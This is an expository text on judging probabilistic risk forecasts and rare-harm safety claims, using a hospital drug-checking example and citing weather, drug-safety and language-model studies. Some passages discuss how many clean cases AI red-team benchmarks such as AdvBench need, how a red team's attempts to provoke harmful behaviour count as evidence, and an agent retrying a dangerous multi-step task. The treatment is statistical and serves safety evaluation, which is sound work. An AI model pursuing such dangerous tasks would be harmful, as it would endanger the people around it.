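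A user study is worth the expense when people see the uncertainty and can ignore it, especially if they have their own knowledge or will see many false alarms. It is also worthwhile when the uncertainty is expressed in words, because people interpret the same words differently. Developers should repeat the study if they change the display. If they replace only the model, a new calculation may be enough, provided the new model raises false alarms about as often as the old one.

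Between these cases, a hospital can learn a good deal from its own records. If pharmacists check a share c of the 200 orders that System B puts at 60%, the expense per thousand orders, in units of L, is

$$E = 200\alpha c + 100 - 80c.$$

At an α of 0.05 this is 100 − 70c, compared with 50 for checking everything, so System B helps only if pharmacists make more than about 71% of the checks. At an α of 0.10 it helps at any level of compliance. The formula assumes that pharmacists skip orders at random. If they use their own knowledge to skip the harmless ones, the realised value will be higher. The hospital can test for this by checking a random sample of the skipped orders.

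## How to judge confidence about rare disasters and under changed conditions

A hospital can learn from spot checks about mistakes that happen every week, but it learns far less about a fatal overdose, which may happen once in many thousands of orders. If a check costs 5 dollars and a missed mistake costs 5,000 dollars, α is 0.001, so the pharmacist should skip a check only when the risk is below 1 in 1,000. If the hospital puts the loss from a death at 5 million dollars, α falls to 1 in a million. The hospital can't tell from a log of 1,000 orders whether a risk is above or below that.

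Both ratios are well below the range of about 0.01 to 0.2 that Price and colleagues focus on when they test forecasts of severe weather. Forecasts can also lose value as the event becomes more extreme. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) tested forecasts of the AE index, which measures magnetic disturbance at high latitudes. As the threshold for an event rose from 800 to 1,200 nanotesla, the value of the basic model fell and a narrower range of users benefited.

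### How many clean cases a safety claim needs

If each of n independent cases has a probability p of harm, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that the orders a system lets through carry a risk of harm below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs 2,995 of them with no harmful ones. Showing a risk below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, because the number of orders needed is about three divided by the risk. If one order turns out to be harmful, the evaluator needs about 4,740 orders instead of 2,995 to show a risk below 1 in 1,000.

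Suppose an improved version of System B cleared 800 orders, none of them harmful. The upper bound on the rate of harmful orders among those it clears would be 0.37%. A pharmacist with an α of 0.02 could skip those checks with some confidence, but one with an α of 0.001 could not.

Someone has to check every cleared order in the test by hand to know that it is harmless. The test needs about 3/α checks, and each costs αL, so the total cost is about 3L for any α. That is $15,000 when the loss L is $5,000, and $15 million when it is $5 million. At 1,000 cleared orders a day, the $15 million test would take more than eight years. A developer could spread the cost over many hospitals if their orders are similar.

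The same limit applies to drug trials. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients given the painkiller. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate could still be 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added comparison groups of patients who did not receive it.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on a risk, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators have companies use the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. A side effect that never occurred in a trial of 300 people would get a frequency of 1 in 100, however rare it really is.

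The rule also assumes that the test would have caught any harm. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. If the hospital's checks catch only half of the harmful orders, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Testing for several kinds of error at once requires more cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists seven critical checks for software that reads financial documents, such as whether it reads the amount, currency and plus or minus sign correctly. If the evaluator wants 95% confidence in all seven bounds together and divides the remaining 5% equally among them, each check needs about 4,940 cases without an error. Engineers who monitor many components have a similar problem. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application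 to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that the usual estimate for a failure that has never occurred is zero, which is inadequate for anyone who wants to avoid risk.

### What current test sets can show

Most AI test sets are too small to support claims about rare harm. The table gives the highest error rate consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

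| Test | Cases | Highest rate consistent with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 1 in 174 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1 in 835 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1 in 1,445 |
| UtilityBench | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Needed for a 1-in-a-million claim | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur also calculated how much a test that finds no harm should shift beliefs about the harm rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts without harm reduce the odds in favour of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result reduces those odds by only 23%.

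A test that tries harder to provoke harmful behaviour can provide more evidence than a longer one. Kaur imagines a red team, a group that tries to provoke such behaviour, whose method succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the harm rate is 0.1%. These rates are invented, and a real team would need to establish its own, because a failed attempt is no evidence of safety if the method succeeds just as often against safe models.

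Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to elicit a behaviour, then projects how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The method could cover billions of queries, far more than anyone could test. But it assumes that the test queries represent future ones and that the trend continues, so it would miss the risk from a new kind of request.

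When an AI agent can retry a dangerous task, how much reassurance a record of no successes provides also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-step task where an agent failed all ten trials of each step. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is no more than 1% over at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same conclusion for only 10 attempts.

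### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people tend to ask who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, recall the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012, after a trial over the failure to warn the public, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter. The scientists were later acquitted.

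Judging forecasts only on the disasters that happened rewards forecasters who always warn. Suppose a hospital committee reviews only the 100 harmful orders out of 1,000. A program that gives every order a 100% probability of harm gets a perfect Brier score of 0 on them, while System B scores 0.32 and System C 0.43. Over all 1,000 orders, the same program scores 0.90, far worse than System B's 0.076 and System C's 0.051.

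The same bias can make honest forecasts look careless. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone predicted such high demand. On days when demand turns out to be extremely high, even calibrated forecasts will usually have been too low. The committee can avoid this bias by grouping orders by the probability the software gave before anyone knew the outcome.

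Giving extra weight to harmful cases doesn't solve the problem. If the Brier score counts each harmful order ten times, a forecaster who believes that the risk is 5% gets the best expected score by announcing about 34%. Lerch and colleagues explain how to emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration. For a quantity such as temperature, one option is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

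$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most z, y is the actual value, and the indicator is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up Brier scores for every threshold z, with more weight w(z) on the thresholds that matter. It scores the forecasts for all days, so it still penalizes false alarms. The safety-weighted scores for yes-or-no events also avoid the dilemma, because they weight users' decision thresholds rather than outcomes.

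A second option, the censored likelihood score, focuses on one region of outcomes, here the extreme ones. If the outcome is extreme, the score depends on the probability density the forecast gave that value. Otherwise, it depends only on the total probability the forecast gave to non-extreme outcomes.

Lerch and colleagues compared these scores in a simulation with three forecasters. The first knows everything predictable about the outcome. The second knows only the outcome's long-run distribution. The third, an "extremist", knows as much as the first but adds a large constant to every forecast. Lower numbers are better in every column.

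| Forecaster | Ordinary score, all cases | Ordinary score, largest 5% only | Threshold-weighted score | Censored likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 | 0.164 |
| Long-run only | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 | 2.205 |

A forecaster who exaggerates the risk of disaster scores best only when the evaluator discards the ordinary cases. The dilemma mainly affects events that are hard to predict, since a forecaster who can predict most disasters scores well on them without exaggerating.

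Weighted scores can reflect what users care about, but they don't make up for having few disasters to test forecasts against. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues tested how often each score identified the correct forecast out of two when only about five observations fell in the extreme region. The ordinary log score did about as well as the weighted scores or better.

### When the base rate changes

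Even a large test may be run under the wrong conditions. Suppose a developer tests System C where 10% of orders are harmful, then sells it to hospitals where 2% or 30% are. Assume that harmful orders look the same everywhere and only their frequency differs, which statisticians call label shift. System C still catches 53% of harmful orders and flags 0.8% of harmless ones, but its probabilities are no longer calibrated.

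| Base rate | Actual risk where it states 5% | Actual risk where it states 88.3% | V at α = 0.03 | V at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 58% | −0.52 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 5% | 88.3% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 17% | 97% | 0 | −0.82 |

At the safer hospital, a pharmacist with an α of 0.03 checks every order because every stated risk is at least 5%, although checking none would be better. The error at the riskier hospital is more dangerous, because a pharmacist with an α of 0.10 skips orders with a stated risk of 5% but an actual risk of 17%.

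If the hospital knows its own base rate o′, it can correct the probabilities by multiplying their odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{o'/(1-o')}{o/(1-o)}.$$

This raises V from −0.52 to 0.52 at the safer hospital and from −0.82 to 0 at the riskier one. The corrected value curve still has a maximum of 0.52, but the maximum is now at the new base rate, so different users benefit most.

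The correction can make the probabilities less accurate if its assumption is wrong. Harmful orders might become more common at a hospital because it treats more patients with failing kidneys, while the risk for each kind of patient stays the same. If the software already takes kidney function into account, its original probabilities are still right, and the correction would make them wrong. The evaluator therefore needs to know why the base rate changed.

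Hospitals often know only a range for their base rate. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, propose averaging net benefit over that range. The evaluator fixes the cost ratio, so that a missed case can count for more than a false alarm, and names the lowest and highest plausible base rates, a and b. The score is then

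$$\frac{1}{\operatorname{logit} b - \operatorname{logit} a}\int_{\operatorname{logit} a}^{\operatorname{logit} b} \text{NB}(\pi)\;d(\operatorname{logit}\pi),$$

where π is the base rate, logit π is the logarithm of its odds, and NB(π) is the net benefit after correcting the probabilities for that base rate. Because the average uses log odds, the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 has about half of its weight on either side of 1 in 1,000. Flores and colleagues derive a shortcut that avoids the integral by limiting the probabilities to a band and computing a log score.

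The band also shows where calibration matters. Suppose software was tested at a base rate of 10%, a pharmacist has an α of 0.05, and hospitals have base rates from 2% to 30%. Once the software's figures are corrected for each hospital's base rate, the pharmacist would, at every hospital, check any order with an original figure above 22% and skip any below 1.3%, so only errors between those figures can change a decision.

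Flores and colleagues applied their approach to predictions of death in a public set of intensive-care records. AUROC was noticeably better for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian ones. At equal death rates, accuracy was also lower for African American patients. The sample was too small to show whether these differences hold for the full set of records.

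The score assumes that each hospital will correct the probabilities using its true base rate. A hospital that uses System C's figures without this correction could do much worse than the score implies. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that base rates may be uncertain or drift over time, and that chance affects the results more when some errors are more serious than others.

### Confidence training that does not transfer

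Language models face larger changes than a new base rate, since users can ask about almost anything. Developers can train a model to predict its own accuracy, but this skill may not carry over to new subjects. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to be right. The multiple-choice questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic.

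Training seemed to work very well. On topics held out from training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Yax and colleagues then compared confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one answer, right or wrong. If H is the entropy, or spread, of the model's probabilities over M options, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}.$$

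A model that always picks the same wrong answer has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

| Qwen3.5-9B tested on | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, similar to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, on topics not used in training | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Across the ten models, confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on questions further away it tracked how consistently a model gave the same answer. For example, the confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked consistency on questions about science or medicine. Consistency is still useful because capable models are often consistent when they are right. But it cannot reveal a wrong answer that a model gives consistently, and this is the kind of error most likely to pass a cautious user's confidence threshold.

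Such errors also occur when an evaluator measures confidence by repeating a question and checking whether the answers agree. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three more answers to each. For four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer. The numbers are small, but they show that agreement among repeated answers cannot rule out a shared mistake.

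Evidence is mixed on whether confidence predictors transfer to new domains. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained predictors in one domain, tested them in another, and found inconsistent improvements. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports more success with a separate "companion" that learns confidence while the main model learns mathematics. The companion carried over to factual questions, though it worked less consistently with some models trained by a different method. Yax and colleagues tested only small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger reasoning models may behave differently. A developer entering a new field still needs labelled cases from that field, including questions that the model answers wrongly every time.

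### When average losses mislead

Even with accurate probabilities, the cost–loss rule can lead to bad decisions, because it minimises average expense. Suppose a firm can spend money each year on a precaution that keeps its wealth constant. Without the precaution, its wealth grows by 10% in a normal year, but there is a 1% chance that it loses everything. C is 0.1 and L is 1.1 times the firm's wealth, so α is 0.09 and, under the rule, the firm should skip the precaution every year. The average wealth of many such firms would grow by 8.9% a year, yet half of them would be gone after 69 years. The average rises only because the surviving firms grow richer, so it is a poor guide for a firm that wants to survive.

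Correlated losses can also do more harm than independent losses with the same average. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same software and each fails on one day in a hundred, for an average of one failure a day. If the failures are independent, usually only a few hospitals at most fail on the same day, and the others can take their patients. If one faulty update causes all the failures, every hospital fails on the same day and none can take another's patients.

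Testing each part of a system separately will not reveal a shared cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which an agent must pass two steps, each with a 1% chance of success. The agent passes both in 1 in 10,000 cases if the steps are independent, but in 1 in 100 if one hidden factor decides both. Tests of the individual steps look the same either way. A hidden factor also weakens the rule of three, since 3,000 orders from one quiet month may all lack the condition that triggers the fault.

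When other people bear the losses, choosing α is a moral question as well as a financial one. At an α of 0.05, System B saved the hospital money, but patients lost more than the hospital gained. Including their losses in L corrects the total, but patients still bear the losses while the hospital keeps the savings. Skipping a million checks saves 5 million dollars, which is more than the 4 million assigned to one death, but the hospital cannot compensate the person who died the way it can repay lost wages.

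Public agencies make such choices when they prepare for hurricanes. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik studied 31 hurricanes that struck the United States between 2005 and 2022. Forecasts guided federal spending on protection, and total damage rose significantly when forecasts underestimated a storm. They estimate that improvements in forecasting since 2007 have cut total costs by 23%, an average of $2 billion per hurricane. However, the agencies that decide how much to spend do not bear most of the damage when they spend too little.

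Some losses have no agreed price. *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (Calvo, 2026) describes a model by Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson that includes injuries, evacuations and the long-term effects of forecast errors. They estimate the average economic cost of an injury at 133,066 dollars. Using such a figure is better than leaving injuries out, but its precision can mislead. If reasonable people's estimates of L differ by a factor of 100, so do their values of α, and the number of clean cases they would require might range from 300 to 30,000.

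### Compounding losses and declining trust

Evaluators can build some of these effects into relative economic value. In *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) add penalties for compounding losses and for false alarms that wear down users' trust. In a conference abstract, Olivetti and colleagues explain that the first penalty applies when a forecast misses several events in a row.

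In the hospital example, suppose that five of System B's 20 missed orders go to patients whom an earlier mistake has already weakened, and that each of these errors does three times the usual damage. At an α of 0.10, the total loss rises from 40L to 50L, and V falls from 0.67 to 0.56. A penalty for false alarms would lower V further.

Olivetti and colleagues used their framework to compare two of ECMWF's forecasting systems, the physics-based IFS HRES and the data-driven AIFS, in cities exposed to weather hazards. In some southern European cities, the physics-based system detected more of the dangerous events, so it was better for users with cheap protection. The data-driven system raised fewer false alarms and was better when protection cost more. The results depended heavily on the assumed penalties and costs, which often led to different conclusions than forecast accuracy alone would suggest.

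The data listed in Olivetti and colleagues' reproducibility package cover about one year of temperature and wind forecasts made five days ahead. In one year, any one city has few extreme events and even fewer sequences of them. The study is good evidence that the penalties matter, but weak evidence about which system a particular city should choose.

### Alternatives to relying on the probabilities

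A cautious user can replace each estimated risk with the upper end of its plausible range, and choose the lowest plausible α. If the true risk in System B's low group is between 1.5% and 4%, a pharmacist with an α of 0.03 would check it, even though the best estimate of 2.5% is below that threshold. This protects the user when samples are small, but requires more checks. It gives little guidance about unprecedented events, because without data the upper end is 100% and the user has to take every precaution.

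Hard limits on error rates avoid the need to put a value on every loss. In the financial-document study, a program must pass seven critical checks, each with its own upper bound on the error rate, so a program that often gets the currency wrong cannot make up for it by reading dates well. Limits suit errors that nobody would accept in exchange for savings elsewhere. But someone still has to choose the permitted rate, and no test can show that the rate is zero. A very strict limit can also do harm if it keeps a useful system from patients.

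Users can also refuse to rely on the probabilities at all. A hospital that considers a fatal mistake a million times as bad as a check should check every order until it has strong evidence that some group of orders is safe. Kaur similarly concludes that when a harm is too rare for any practical AI safety benchmark to detect, evaluators should require other kinds of evidence instead of bigger benchmarks. Always taking the precaution works well when it is easy and harmless, but works badly when the precaution can itself cause serious losses, as with evacuating a city or withholding a drug.

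Reducing a possible loss is often easier than proving it unlikely. If the pharmacy's equipment physically prevents very large doses, and this cuts the worst loss from $5 million to $50,000, α rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The hospital then needs about 30,000 clean cases instead of 3 million. It could start by checking every order, exempt one group of orders at a time as evidence accumulates, and keep checking a random sample in case conditions change.
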